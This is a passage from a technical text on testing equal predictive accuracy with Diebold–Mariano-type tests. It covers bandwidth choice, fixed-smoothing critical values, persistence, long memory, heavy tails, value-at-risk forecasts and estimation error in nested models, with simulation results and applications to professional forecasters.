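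Where a row lists two bandwidths, the first is for 40 forecasts and the second for 120. The normal and fixed-smoothing figures in each pair come from the same statistics, so they differ only because of the critical values. With 40 forecasts and normal critical values, raising M from 3 to 6 lowers the size only from 15.3% to 13.3%. Keeping M at 3 and switching to fixed-smoothing critical values lowers it to 10.5%, and making both changes lowers it to 6.4%.

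Choosing the bandwidth from the data doesn't eliminate over-rejection. Coroneo and Iacone tried Newey and West's automatic procedure with normal critical values, and the test's size was 14.0% with 40 forecasts. Filtering out some of the autocorrelation first reduced the size to 10.8%, but the same step made the size worse when the dependence was short.

They also tried a bootstrap, which builds thousands of artificial records from randomly chosen stretches of the real one and takes the critical value from their test statistics. Its size was between 3.0% and 5.3% in the same setting. It is a sound alternative to the fixed-smoothing tests but needs much more computing.

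In another experiment, they compared a model with estimated coefficients against a forecast of zero. With 150 observations for estimation, 120 one-step forecasts, and errors with an autocorrelation of 0.8, the test that used only the sample variance had a size of 13%. The fixed-smoothing tests and the bootstrap stayed close to 5%.

### A simulation with longer dependence

Shin and Schor compared more of these tests in a design adapted from McCracken, where the dependence can last much longer than h − 1 lags. The target series has mean μ, and each shock affects it for h periods, with its weight halving each period. Forecast 1 is always zero. Forecast 2 is the average of the latest R observations. The zero forecast ignores μ and the rolling average contains estimation error, so Shin and Schor chose μ to make their expected squared losses equal. For one-step forecasts and R = 25, that requires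 μ = 0.2.

Neighbouring rolling averages share most of their data, so the loss differential is autocorrelated over up to R − 1 lags, a problem discussed in a later section. For each combination of horizon, window and number of forecasts, Shin and Schor drew 5,000 samples and tested at the 5% level. The figures below are averages over windows of 25, 75, 125 and 175 observations.

| Test | Size, P = 75, h = 1 | Size, P = 75, h = 3 | Size, P = 75, h = 12 | Size, P = 1,000, h = 12 |
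|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Bartlett, small M, normal | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Bartlett, large M, normal | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Bartlett, large M, fixed-b | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Cosine, t(B) | 5.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Block means, 5 blocks | 5.5% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 5.7% |

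At P = 75 the small M is 4 and the large M is 12. With normal critical values, the larger bandwidth barely helps at twelve steps and increases over-rejection at one step, where the size rises from 5.9% to 9.9%. This happens because the fixed-b critical value for a 10% test is 2.00 at b = 0.16, so using 1.96 gives a size slightly above 10% even if the estimate captures all the dependence. With the fixed-b 5% critical value of 2.44, the same statistic has a size of 4.4% to 5.2%.

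With 1,000 forecasts the choice hardly matters at this horizon, because b is only 0.042 at the large bandwidth. With 25 forecasts and a twelve-step horizon, the original test has an average size of 35% and the corrected test 13%. The fixed-b test also starts to over-reject, at 8%, while the cosine test stays at 5%.

Shin and Schor repeated the exercise with a series whose loss differential is autocorrelated only up to lag h − 1, as the original estimator assumes. At P = 75 and h = 12, the original test still had a size of 15.5%, compared with 4.8% for the fixed-b test and 4.3% for the cosine test. Estimating eleven autocovariances from 75 observations is therefore enough to cause over-rejection at this horizon, and long dependence is not the main cause. The block-means test did less well in this design, with a size of 9.3% for five blocks at P = 1,000 and h = 3.

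### What the repairs cost in power

To measure power, Shin and Schor kept the rolling window at 25 observations but set μ for windows of 75, 125 or 175, so that the zero forecast is better. The table gives size-corrected power:

| Test | Size-corrected power, P = 75, h = 1 | Size-corrected power, P = 1,000, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original or corrected | 8.6% | 75.1% |
| Bartlett, small M | 10.4% | 76.6% |
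| Bartlett, large M | 12.7% | 80.6% |
| Cosine | 12.1% | 81.2% |
| Block means, 2 blocks | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Block means, 5 blocks | 12.4% | 56.8% |
| Block means, 10 blocks | 11.9% | 70.9% |

The large-bandwidth Bartlett test has the same power with normal and fixed-b critical values, because the size correction replaces both sets of critical values. With 75 forecasts, all the tests detect the difference only about 9% to 13% of the time, hardly more often than they reject a true null. Most of this low power is unavoidable, because with a window of 25 and a μ set for 75, the expected loss differential at one step is 1/75 − 1/25 = −0.027, which is about half the standard error of d̄.

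Shin and Schor conclude that the better size control does not meaningfully reduce power in their designs. But with 16 one-step forecasts, where the simple variance estimate was already right, the periodogram test in the previous section had clearly less power than the corrected Diebold–Mariano test.

Lazarus and colleagues worked out the general trade-off between size and power for testing the mean of a normal series. For a two-sided 5% test with the Bartlett estimator and fixed-b critical values, their formulas reduce to:

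over-rejection ≈ 0.115 × ω/M

largest loss of power ≈ 0.56 × M/P

For a first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ, ω is 2ρ/(1 − ρ²). Doubling the bandwidth M halves the over-rejection and doubles the loss of power relative to an ideal test that uses the true long-run variance. With ρ = 0.7 and P = 200, a bandwidth of 19 gives an over-rejection of 1.7 percentage points and a power loss of 5.3 points.

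Their bandwidth rule, M = 1.3 × √P, minimises 0.9 times the squared over-rejection plus 0.1 times the squared loss of power, with ρ set to 0.7. The constant would be 0.75 if size and power counted equally, and 2.42 if ρ were 0.9. More persistent differentials therefore need a larger bandwidth than the rule gives. These tests also fail when dependence is close to a unit root, as the next section describes.

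The formulas are also optimistic for the Bartlett estimator in samples of ordinary length. In simulations of the same case, with ρ = 0.7 and P = 200, the textbook test with M = 5 and normal critical values over-rejected by nearly 9 percentage points and lost 3 points of power. Setting M equal to P reduced power by 23 points. In regressions with 200 observations and the same degree of dependence, the textbook test had a size of 18.0%, compared with 10.8% for the fixed-b test and 9.7% for the cosine test, so these two tests removed most of the over-rejection but not all of it.

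### Forty quarters of output forecasts

The tests disagree about Shin and Schor's example from the previous section, which compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast of US output growth. The loss is the squared error, and a positive statistic favours the survey. The 40 loss differentials give these results at the 5% level:

| Test | Bandwidth | Statistic | Critical value | Reject? |
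|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | sample variance | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | sample variance | 2.76 | 2.02, from t(39) | Yes |
| Bartlett, normal | M = 4 | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Bartlett, fixed-b | M = 9 | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Cosine | B = 4 | 1.83 | 2.78, from t(4) | No |
| Periodogram | m = 3 | 1.98 | 2.45, from t(6) | No |
| Block means | 5 blocks | 2.15 | 2.78, from t(4) | No |

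For the fixed-b test, b is 9/40 = 0.225, and the formula gives 1.96 + 0.668 + 0.021 − 0.006 = 2.64.

The statistics fall because the other variance estimates are larger than the sample variance. The Bartlett estimate with M = 9 is about 1.5 times as large, the periodogram estimate twice as large and the cosine estimate 2.3 times. The fixed-b, periodogram and block-means statistics are 2.26, 1.98 and 2.15, so these tests would reject at the normal critical value of 1.96 and fail to reject only because their own critical values are larger. The statistic of 2.24 at M = 4 is also just below the fixed-b critical value for that bandwidth, 2.26.

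Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing tests when they disagree with the standard tests, because the standard tests over-reject in samples of this length. The evidence for the survey is still not negligible, since the fixed-b, periodogram and block-means tests all reject at the 10% level and only the cosine test does not.

Their software also draws a plot that shows how much the test result depends on the bandwidth. For each bandwidth M, it computes the fixed-b test on the real data. It then fits a time-series model to the differentials, simulates from it, and plots the estimated over-rejection against the largest loss of power. Crosses mark the bandwidths at which the test rejects, and circles mark the others.

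For the output forecasts, the test rejects only at M = 1, 2 and 3. For forecasts of unemployment four quarters ahead, it rejects only at M = 1 in 1997–2006, but at every bandwidth in 1987–1996. The plot helps identify results that depend on one setting, but its estimates of size and power are uncertain because the fitted model comes from the same 40 observations. If a researcher picks the bandwidth after seeing where the crosses are, the test no longer has a size of 5%.

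### Professional forecasters in the US and the euro area

Coroneo and Iacone ran the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. They took the US survey's median forecasts of output growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate, for the current quarter and each of the next four, and compared them with no-change forecasts made from the data available at the time. They judged both against the first published figures, under squared loss. The full sample runs from 1987 to 2016, and they also tested each decade separately. Four variables and five horizons give 20 comparisons per period. Counting the rejections at the 5% level in their tables, all of them in favour of the survey, gives:

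| Period | Forecasts | Original, normal | Bartlett, fixed-b | Periodogram, t(2m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2016 | 120 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| 1987–1996 | 40 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| 1997–2006 | 40 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2007–2016 | 40 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

When the three decades are tested separately, the original test rejects in 27 of 60 cases, the fixed-b test in 13 and the periodogram test in 10. Shin and Schor later reproduced every statistic in the study to two decimal places.

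The forecasts of current-quarter unemployment from 2007 to 2016 show one source of the disagreement. The original statistic is 2.83, the Bartlett statistic with M = 6 is 1.81 and the periodogram statistic is 1.57. The original test uses only the sample variance for a current-quarter forecast, but the loss differentials had autocorrelations of 0.67 at one quarter and 0.30 at two. Most of this autocorrelation came from the no-change benchmark, whose errors had autocorrelations of 0.70 and 0.62 at these lags, compared with 0.26 and 0.21 for the survey. A no-change forecast is too low quarter after quarter while unemployment climbs, as it did in the financial crisis.

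Coroneo and Iacone conclude that part of the survey's apparent advantage was spurious. We can't tell from the statistics alone which of the original test's extra rejections are false and which reflect real differences that the fixed-smoothing tests missed. With 120 forecasts, the fixed-b test rejects in favor of the survey in 13 of the 20 comparisons, so some of the non-rejections in the ten-year samples probably reflect low power. The original test's extra rejections are still weak evidence, because its size is well above 5% in samples this short.

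For the euro area, Coroneo and Iacone used the average forecasts of output growth and inflation one, two and five years ahead from the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. Their sample was 44 quarterly observations from 2006 to 2016. At the 10% level, the original test favours the survey over a no-change forecast in three of the six comparisons: growth at one and two years, with statistics of 2.09 and 1.80, and inflation at two years, with 1.75. The fixed-b test rejects only for growth at two years, and the periodogram test never rejects. None of the tests rejects at five years, and the sample contains little information at that horizon because 44 quarters include only two non-overlapping five-year spans.

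## Very persistent or heavy-tailed loss differentials

Even with fixed-smoothing critical values, the test assumes that dependence between loss differentials dies out well within the sample and that the differentials have finite variance. If either assumption fails, the test can reject a true null most of the time.

### When dependence lasts as long as the sample

In their study of strong dependence, Coroneo and Iacone write the loss differential as its mean plus a persistent deviation:

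d_t = μ + y_t, where y_t = ρ y_{t−1} + u_t and ρ = e^{c/P}

The u's are weakly dependent shocks, and c is zero or negative. If c = 0, then ρ = 1 and the differential has a unit root, so the effect of a shock never fades. If c = −5, ρ is 0.90 for 50 forecasts and 0.99 for 500. Tying ρ to P is a mathematical device that gives a large-sample theory for cases where the effect of a shock lasts for a sizeable share of the record, as when ρ is 0.9 and the record covers 50 quarters.

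In this setting the deviations y_t wander over a range proportional to √P. Their average wanders just as much, so d̄ doesn't settle at μ as the sample grows, and the numerator of the test statistic, √P × d̄, grows in proportion to P. The denominator grows more slowly. With the Bartlett estimator and a small M, the autocovariances in the estimate are all about as large as the sample variance, which is proportional to P. The Bartlett weights add up to M, so σ̂² is roughly M times the sample variance, and σ̂ is proportional to √(MP). The statistic is therefore proportional to √(P/M), and the exact result is

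√(M/P) × DM → (average of the path) / (standard deviation of the path around its average)

where the path is the continuous curve that the deviations trace out in the limit. For a random walk, the ratio on the right is typically around 1 in size. With 100 forecasts and M = 4, the statistic is then typically around 5, far beyond 1.96. The mean μ doesn't appear in the formula, because the wandering of d̄ swamps it, so the statistic diverges whether or not the null is true.

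If M is instead a fixed share of P, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so the statistic no longer diverges. But μ drops out of this limit too, so in large samples the test rejects a false null no more often than a true one. The limit also has fatter tails than the fixed-b distribution, so the test still over-rejects with fixed-b critical values. The periodogram estimator has the same two problems, with a large m (the number of cycles) corresponding to a small M.

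When ρ is further from 1, the test can still detect a false null, but it loses power as ρ rises, as in the first section's simulation. As a result, a good forecast can be harder to distinguish from a poor benchmark than from a close rival, which Coroneo and Iacone call perverse. Suppose the good forecast has 50 one-step comparisons with each. Against the close rival, the mean differential is 0.2 and the differentials are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the mean is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Against the poor benchmark, the mean differential is 1, five times as large, but ρ is 0.85 and the shocks have variance 1, so the mean is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. The larger standard error is correct, because when a benchmark is too high for twelve quarters in a row, its errors are closer to one long mistake than to twelve separate ones. But a researcher may misread the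 non-rejection as a sign that the poor benchmark is nearly as good.

### Rejection rates near a unit root

Coroneo and Iacone checked the theory with a simulated series, y_t = α + x_{t−1} + u_t, in which x is a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ. Forecast 1 uses x but leaves out the constant α, and forecast 2 uses only the constant. They chose α so that the two forecasts had equal expected squared losses, or so that forecast 1's was lower by 1. The persistent part of the loss differential comes from x², which has an autoregressive coefficient of φ², or 0.72 when φ is 0.85.

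The table shows how often the Bartlett test with fixed-b critical values rejected at the 5% level in 10,000 samples of 50 forecasts. Each pair lists the rejection rate when the null is true, then the rate when it is false.

| φ | M = 2 | M = 7 | M = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% / 88.5% | 5.2% / 81.7% | 5.1% / 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% / 58.3% | 5.6% / 48.2% | 5.6% / 37.9% |
| 0.75 | 13.4% / 24.4% | 9.2% / 12.0% | 8.3% / 9.9% |
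| 0.85 | 23.7% / 21.7% | 15.5% / 9.3% | 12.8% / 7.2% |
| 0.95 | 55.6% / 53.0% | 38.0% / 34.3% | 28.4% / 24.7% |
| 0.99 | 82.7% / 82.6% | 71.0% / 70.6% | 54.5% / 54.1% |

When φ is 0.85 or higher, the test rejects the false null slightly less often than the true one. The skewness of the differential probably explains this. Large values of x are rare but greatly increase forecast 2's loss, so when the null is true, most samples make forecast 2 look better than it is. Giving forecast 1 a real advantage moves the typical sample back towards a tie.

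Doubling the sample to 100 forecasts helps when persistence is moderate. At φ = 0.75 and M = 10, size is 7.8% and power is 23.7%. At φ = 0.95, size is still 30.9%. The most cautious setting tested, a periodogram with a single cycle, has a size of 18.4% at φ = 0.95 with 50 forecasts. Even at φ = 0, it detects the difference only 35.6% of the time. Automatic bandwidth rules would avoid the worst settings but would not solve the problem.

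In earlier simulations, Clark (1999) also found that all the common tests of equal accuracy had some size distortion in small samples, and broadly similar power once this was corrected. The working paper *Finite-sample properties of tests for forecast equivalence* describes the power as "modest or even low". Khalaf and Saunders (2017), in *Monte Carlo forecast evaluation with persistent data*, found that many existing methods, including several bootstraps, over-reject when the data are highly persistent, so the bootstrap that worked well in the previous section does not solve this problem. They instead simulate the test statistic from a parametric model of the null hypothesis. This method had the correct size and good power in their simulations, but the researcher must specify such a model, which is difficult for a survey or an expert's forecast.

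### Inflation forecasts against the 2% target

Coroneo and Iacone use this kind of benchmark in their empirical example. They forecast year-on-year euro-area inflation for the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020 with a first-order autoregression, re-estimated on the latest ten years of data. They compare it with two benchmarks, a constant 2% forecast and average inflation over the latest ten years. Inflation stayed below target for much of the period, and the errors of the 2% forecast had an autocorrelation of 0.93.

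The table compares the autoregression with the 2% forecast. The last three columns give the test statistics, where an asterisk marks a rejection at the 5% level using fixed-smoothing critical values.

| Quarters ahead | Average squared error, autoregression | Average squared error, 2% | Autocorrelation of d_t | Bartlett, M = 2 | Periodogram, m = 3 | Periodogram, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
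| 1 | 0.14 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 4.09* | 2.56* | 2.14 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 3.54* | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 2.70* | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

One quarter ahead, the benchmark's average loss is ten times that of the autoregression, but the periodogram test with m = 2 doesn't reject equal predictive ability. Coroneo and Iacone discard the results for small M and large m because those settings over-reject at this level of autocorrelation, and they suspect that the remaining non-rejections reflect low power. They find the Bartlett test with M = P slightly more convincing. It rejects one quarter ahead, but barely, with a statistic of 4.82 against a critical value of about 4.8.

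They recommend first testing the loss differential for a unit root, which would be a warning sign. They use the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, whose null hypothesis is that the series has a unit root. For the differentials against the 2% forecast, the test doesn't reject at the 5% level at any horizon, which suggests that the Diebold–Mariano results are unreliable.

The warning is imprecise, though, because unit-root tests have little power in short samples. The same test also fails to reject a unit root in the autoregression's own forecast errors at every horizon except one quarter. Coroneo and Iacone attribute this to low power, since those errors are persistent but probably don't have a unit root. A rejection doesn't rule out size distortion either. The test rejects a unit root in the differential against the ten-year average five quarters ahead, although its autocorrelation is 0.84, a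 level at which the simulations show serious over-rejection of equal predictive ability. Ulrich Müller has designed a test of the mean for series this persistent, but it needs more observations than most forecast comparisons have.

### Long memory

Financial data raise a related problem at much larger sample sizes. A series has long memory if its autocovariances decline so slowly that their sum is infinite. At long lags j, they are proportional to j^(2d−1), where d is the memory parameter, between 0 and 0.5. With d = 0.4, the autocovariance at lag 100 is still about 40% of the one at lag 1, if the formula holds from the first lag, compared with 0.003% for a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9. The standard error of an average of P observations shrinks in proportion to P^(d−1/2), so halving it when d = 0.4 takes about a thousand times as many observations.

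Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, worked out when the loss differential inherits long memory from the target series or the forecasts. Under squared loss, this depends largely on bias. Squaring a biased forecast's error produces a cross term, twice the bias times the error's deviation from its mean, through which the differential inherits the forecast's full memory. If both forecasts are unbiased, the cross terms vanish and only squares and products remain, which have weaker memory. If the target and the two forecasts are then unrelated series with d = 0.4, the differential has d = 0.3. If they have d = 0.25, it has no long memory. Bias is common in practice. The VIX index, for example, is a biased forecast of stock market volatility because it includes the premium investors pay to insure against volatility.

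They prove that if the differential has long memory, the size of the usual test approaches 100% as the sample grows. In their simulations with a memory parameter of d = 0.4 and 50 observations, the size was about 65% with normal critical values and about 40% with fixed-b critical values and a Bartlett bandwidth of 0.8P. With 2,000 observations, the size was somewhat higher.

They consider two repairs, both of which start by estimating d. The first, the memory and autocorrelation consistent estimator, rescales the statistic by P^(1/2−d) instead of √P and keeps the normal critical values. The second keeps the ordinary fixed-b statistic and uses critical values that depend on d. In simulations, both over-rejected somewhat, more so as d increased, but the second controlled size better. In their application to S&P 500 volatility, the conventional tests favoured models that included the VIX, but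 in most cases the improvement was not significant under the robust tests. Coroneo and Iacone think this approach suits the thousands of observations in such data but can't be applied to the short samples of macroeconomics.

### Losses with infinite variance

The variance can also fail to exist. A heavy tail has index κ if the probability of a value beyond x is roughly proportional to x^(−κ) when x is large. The variance is infinite if κ is below 2, and the mean doesn't exist if κ is below 1. Squared loss halves the index, because a squared error exceeds x when the error exceeds √x in absolute value. Forecast errors with κ = 3, for example, have squares with κ = 1.5.

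Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, derived how the test behaves when κ is between 1 and 2. They assume that the series is stationary, that dependence fades and that extreme values don't come in very long clusters. A few extreme observations then dominate both the sum of the differentials and the estimate of its spread, however large the sample. The statistic converges to a ratio of two dependent, non-normal random variables, and this ratio is skewed if extreme values are more common on one side.

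Suppose the loss differential has a true mean of zero but is usually slightly negative and occasionally hugely positive. Many samples contain too few of the huge values, so the sample mean is negative and the estimated variance is too small. The statistic is then large and negative, and the test favours the forecast that occasionally has very large losses.

Frederiksen and colleagues simulated loss differentials with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, where 90% of the extreme shocks were positive. The table shows how often two tests at the 5% level rejected a true null:

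| κ | Diebold–Mariano, P = 1,000 | Diebold–Mariano, P = 100,000 | Subsampling, P = 1,000 | Subsampling, P = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.7 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

More data barely help the Diebold–Mariano test when the loss differentials are heavy-tailed and skewed. With 1,000 observations, its size was between 4.9% and 7.6% when extremes were equally common on both sides, so skewness causes most of the size distortion.

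The subsampling test takes its critical values from the data and has been proved valid in large samples, whether or not the variance is finite. The researcher divides the sum of the differentials by the square root of their sum of squares, then computes the same ratio for every run of about 1.5 × √P consecutive observations. The test rejects if the full-sample ratio lies outside the middle 95% of the ratios from these runs. It doesn't require an estimate of the long-run variance or the tail index κ. But 40 quarterly forecasts would give runs of nine observations, only four of which fit into the sample without overlapping, and the simulations start at 1,000 observations. The test also has little power when κ is close to 1.

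One study applied the Diebold–Mariano test and a subsampling test to ten methods of forecasting risk in the won–dollar exchange rate, using 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. The target was the 5% value at risk, the return that the exchange rate should fall below on only 5% of days. The Diebold–Mariano test favoured one method, based on a model of changing volatility, over each of the other nine. The subsampling test could not distinguish it from three simple methods that use the latest 125, 250 or 500 days. The loss differentials between the favoured method and the 500-day method had a tail index of about 1.5, and the 500-day method had the larger loss in about 86% of the largest ones.

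Heavy tails may not fully explain the disagreement. The Diebold–Mariano test rejected in favour of the volatility model, but by the argument above, skewness of this kind should make it over-reject in favour of the 500-day method. The subsampling ratio was 5.23, inside an interval from −2.09 to 6.29. The short-run ratios aren't centred on zero when the true mean isn't zero, so the high upper limit of 6.29 may partly reflect a real advantage of the volatility model.

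### Rejections in favour of the wrong forecast

Forecasts of extreme risk cause problems for these tests even when the variance is finite. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, simulated daily returns from a fat-tailed Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and compared the correct value at risk with one that wrongly assumed a normal distribution. For a portfolio of $1,000,000, the correct 1% value at risk is a loss of $26,147, while the normal distribution gives $22,995.

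The usual loss function for such forecasts is tick loss, which is 99% of the gap between the return and the forecast on days when the return falls below the forecast, and 1% of the gap on other days. The riskier forecast therefore has a tick loss about $32 lower on an ordinary day, while the correct forecast has one about $3,120 lower on a day with a loss above $26,147. A loss above $22,995 has a probability of about 1.5% a day, so about 2% of one-year records contain none, and in those records the riskier forecast has the lower tick loss every day even though it is wrong.

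Bauer calls a rejection in favour of the wrong forecast a type III error. The table gives the rates of rejection in favour of the right and the wrong forecast, in that order, for a two-sided 5% test:

| Days | 1% level, constant volatility | 1% level, changing volatility | 10% level, changing volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.9% / 3.8% | 0.5% / 10.1% | 26.9% / 0.1% |
| 500 | 2.3% / 3.8% | 1.0% / 5.5% | 33.4% / 0.0% |
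| 1,000 | 5.4% / 1.4% | 2.6% / 3.1% | 47.6% / 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 15.2% / 0.3% | 8.6% / 0.8% | 72.7% / 0.0% |

With one year of data and changing volatility, a rejection at the 1% level is about twenty times as likely to favour the wrong forecast as the right one. Samples that get the sign of the difference wrong also tend to underestimate its variance, which skews the test statistic. Bauer doubts that bootstrapped critical values can fix this, because a short sample without enough bad days doesn't represent the process that produced it.

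The asymmetry matters for regulation. If a bank understates its risk by reporting its 2.5% value at risk instead of the 1% figure, the test detects this only 5.1% of the time with one year of data and 37.4% of the time with four. Evaluating value at risk jointly with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, raises power in long samples, from 15.2% to 36.1% with 2,500 days and constant volatility. Bauer also cites Deng and Qiu, who found that a one-sided test of joint forecasts seldom favoured the inferior model, so the problem may be smaller in other designs.

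### Tests that do not need weak dependence

The sequential tests that Henzi and Ziegel proposed in 2021 and Choe and Ramdas in 2023 avoid estimating the long-run variance. Such a test works like a series of bets that forecast 1 will have the larger loss. The researcher starts with one unit of money and, before each period, stakes a share λ_t of it, chosen from past data alone. The outcome multiplies the money by 1 + λ_t d_t. If the expected differential given the past is never positive, no staking rule can make the money grow on average, whatever the dependence between periods. The probability that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, so the researcher can reject at the 5% level as soon as it does, without fixing the number of forecasts in advance. The stakes must be small enough that the money can't become negative, even at the lowest possible d_t. This is easy to ensure for probability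 forecasts under squared loss, where d_t always lies between −1 and 1. Squared errors of inflation forecasts have no upper limit, and Coroneo and Iacone note that this may restrict the use of these tests. A researcher could cap the losses, but the test would then compare capped losses, and a cap far above the typical loss requires stakes so small that the money grows slowly and the test has little power.

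## Estimated parameters and nested models

When forecasts come from models with estimated coefficients, part of each loss is due to estimation error, and the researcher has to decide whether to include that part when comparing the forecasts.

### Two questions about accuracy

Shin and Schor's simulations use two forecasts, a constant zero (model 1) and the average of the latest R observations (model 2). Suppose the series has a true mean of 0.1 and independent shocks with variance 1. If the true mean were known, model 2 would have an expected squared error of 1.00 and model 1 would have 1.01, because ignoring the mean adds 0.1². These are the population-level losses, and model 2's is lower.

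An average of R observations has a variance of 1/R around the true mean, so model 2's actual forecasts have an expected squared error of 1 + 1/R, which is the finite-sample loss. With 25 observations this loss is 1.04, and the zero forecast is more accurate even though it comes from the wrong model. The two models tie at 100 observations, and model 2 is more accurate with more than 100.

Testing whether the mean differs from zero requires the population-level comparison, while choosing a forecast requires the finite-sample one.

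These two models are nested, because model 1 is model 2 with its coefficient set to zero. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, worked out when nested regressions have equal expected squared error. For one-step forecasts from a rolling window, if the shocks have constant variance σ², each extra coefficient adds about σ²/R to the expected squared error. A model with k extra predictors therefore forecasts as accurately as the smaller one when those predictors explain a variance of kσ²/R. Under the expanding scheme the estimates improve over time, so the extra predictors need to explain only about 0.69 times as much variance when P = R.

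In their 2010 chapter, Clark and McCracken applied this to a simulated version of US inflation, in which the larger model adds an index of economic activity. The shocks have variance 0.8 and the index has variance 0.59. With R = P = 100, the formula implies that the two models forecast equally well when the coefficient on the index is √(0.8/(100 × 0.59)) = 0.117. Their simulations put this value slightly higher, at 0.1245, which is about half the coefficient estimated from US data. With a coefficient of that size, the index would affect inflation, but including it would not improve the forecasts.

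### The extra variance from estimated coefficients

West dealt with the population-level question. Let f_t(β) be the loss differential in period t if the coefficient is β, let β* be the true value, and let β̂_t be the estimate behind the forecast for period t. A first-order expansion around β* gives

d̄ ≈ average of f_t(β*) + F × average of (β̂_t − β*)

where F is the expected slope of the loss differential with respect to the coefficient. The estimation error β̂_t − β* is itself approximately B times an average of h_s over the estimation sample. In a regression, h_s is the predictor times the regression error in period s, and B is one over the predictor's mean square.

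Both parts of d̄ are therefore averages, and in large samples d̄ is approximately normal. With a single coefficient, the variance of √P × d̄ is

Ω = S_ff + 2λ₁FB × S_fh + λ₂(FB)² × S_hh

S_ff is the long-run variance of the differential at the true coefficient, which the Diebold–Mariano test already estimates. S_hh is the long-run variance of h, and S_fh is the long-run covariance between the differential and h. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend on the estimation scheme and on π = P/R, as Clark and McCracken set out:

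| Scheme | Weight | Formula | π = 0.1 | π = 1 | π = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | λ₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | λ₂ | π | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Rolling | λ₁ | π/2 if π ≤ 1, otherwise 1 − 1/(2π) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Rolling | λ₂ | π − π²/3 if π ≤ 1, otherwise 1 − 1/(3π) | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Expanding | λ₁ | 1 − ln(1 + π)/π | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Expanding | λ₂ | 2[1 − ln(1 + π)/π] | 0.09 | 0.61 | 1.28 |

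The fixed scheme is the easiest to follow because it has a single estimation error, with variance B²S_hh/R. Multiplying d̄ by √P scales this variance by P, giving (P/R)B²S_hh. The covariance term is zero because the estimation sample and the forecast period don't overlap.

The ordinary Diebold–Mariano variance is enough if P is small relative to R, because all the weights are then close to zero. It is also enough when F is zero, as in the most common case, where the models are estimated by least squares and the forecasts are judged by squared error. The slope of a squared error with respect to a coefficient is −2 times the predictor times the error, and least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with the predictors, so the expected slope is zero. The same argument applies whenever the researcher uses the same loss function to estimate the models and judge the forecasts. Under the expanding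 scheme, the two extra terms can also cancel exactly.

However, Clark and McCracken report that estimation error matters even under squared loss if early data releases contain noise and statistical agencies later revise them.

Linex loss shows what happens when F isn't zero. Suppose electricity demand, measured as a deviation from its mean, is independent and normal with variance 1, and the loss is exp(e) − e − 1. Forecast 1 is the average of past demand, which is a least-squares estimate. Forecast 2 is a constant 1.1. At the true mean of zero, both have an expected loss of about 0.65, so the population-level null is true. Here S_ff = 2.08, F = −0.65, S_fh = 1.10, and B and S_hh are both 1, which gives

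Ω = 2.08 − 1.43λ₁ + 0.42λ₂

A researcher who ignores estimation error uses 2.08 as the variance. The table shows the correct variance and the resulting large-sample size of a two-sided 5% test:

| Scheme | Ω, P/R = 1 | Size, P/R = 1 | Ω, P/R = 5 | Size, P/R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.50 | 7.4% | 4.18 | 16.7% |
| Expanding | 1.90 | 4.0% | 1.70 | 3.0% |
| Rolling | 1.65 | 2.8% | 1.19 | 1.0% |

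The fixed scheme over-rejects because estimation error adds variance and no covariance term offsets it. Under the other schemes, unexpectedly high demand immediately raises the loss differential, but it also raises later averages. Forecast 1 then does better because higher forecasts have lower losses under this loss function, so the two effects partly cancel.

### Why nested models break the test

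West's theory requires Ω to be positive. With nested models, the population-level null means that the extra coefficients are zero. The two models then have identical errors at the true coefficients, so the differential is zero in every period. S_ff, S_fh and F are also zero, and therefore so is Ω.

The differential isn't exactly zero in practice, because the researcher has to estimate the extra coefficients. Suppose the small model forecasts zero, the large model forecasts β̂x, and the outcome is a shock u that x doesn't help to predict. The loss differential is

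d = u² − (u − β̂x)² = 2uβ̂x − β̂²x²

Suppose u and x have mean zero and variance 1, and the researcher estimates β̂ on a rolling window, which gives it a variance of 1/R. The term 2uβ̂x then has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 2/√R. As R and P grow together, the numerator √P × d̄ and the denominator σ̂ shrink to zero at the same rate. Their ratio converges in distribution to a non-normal random variable.

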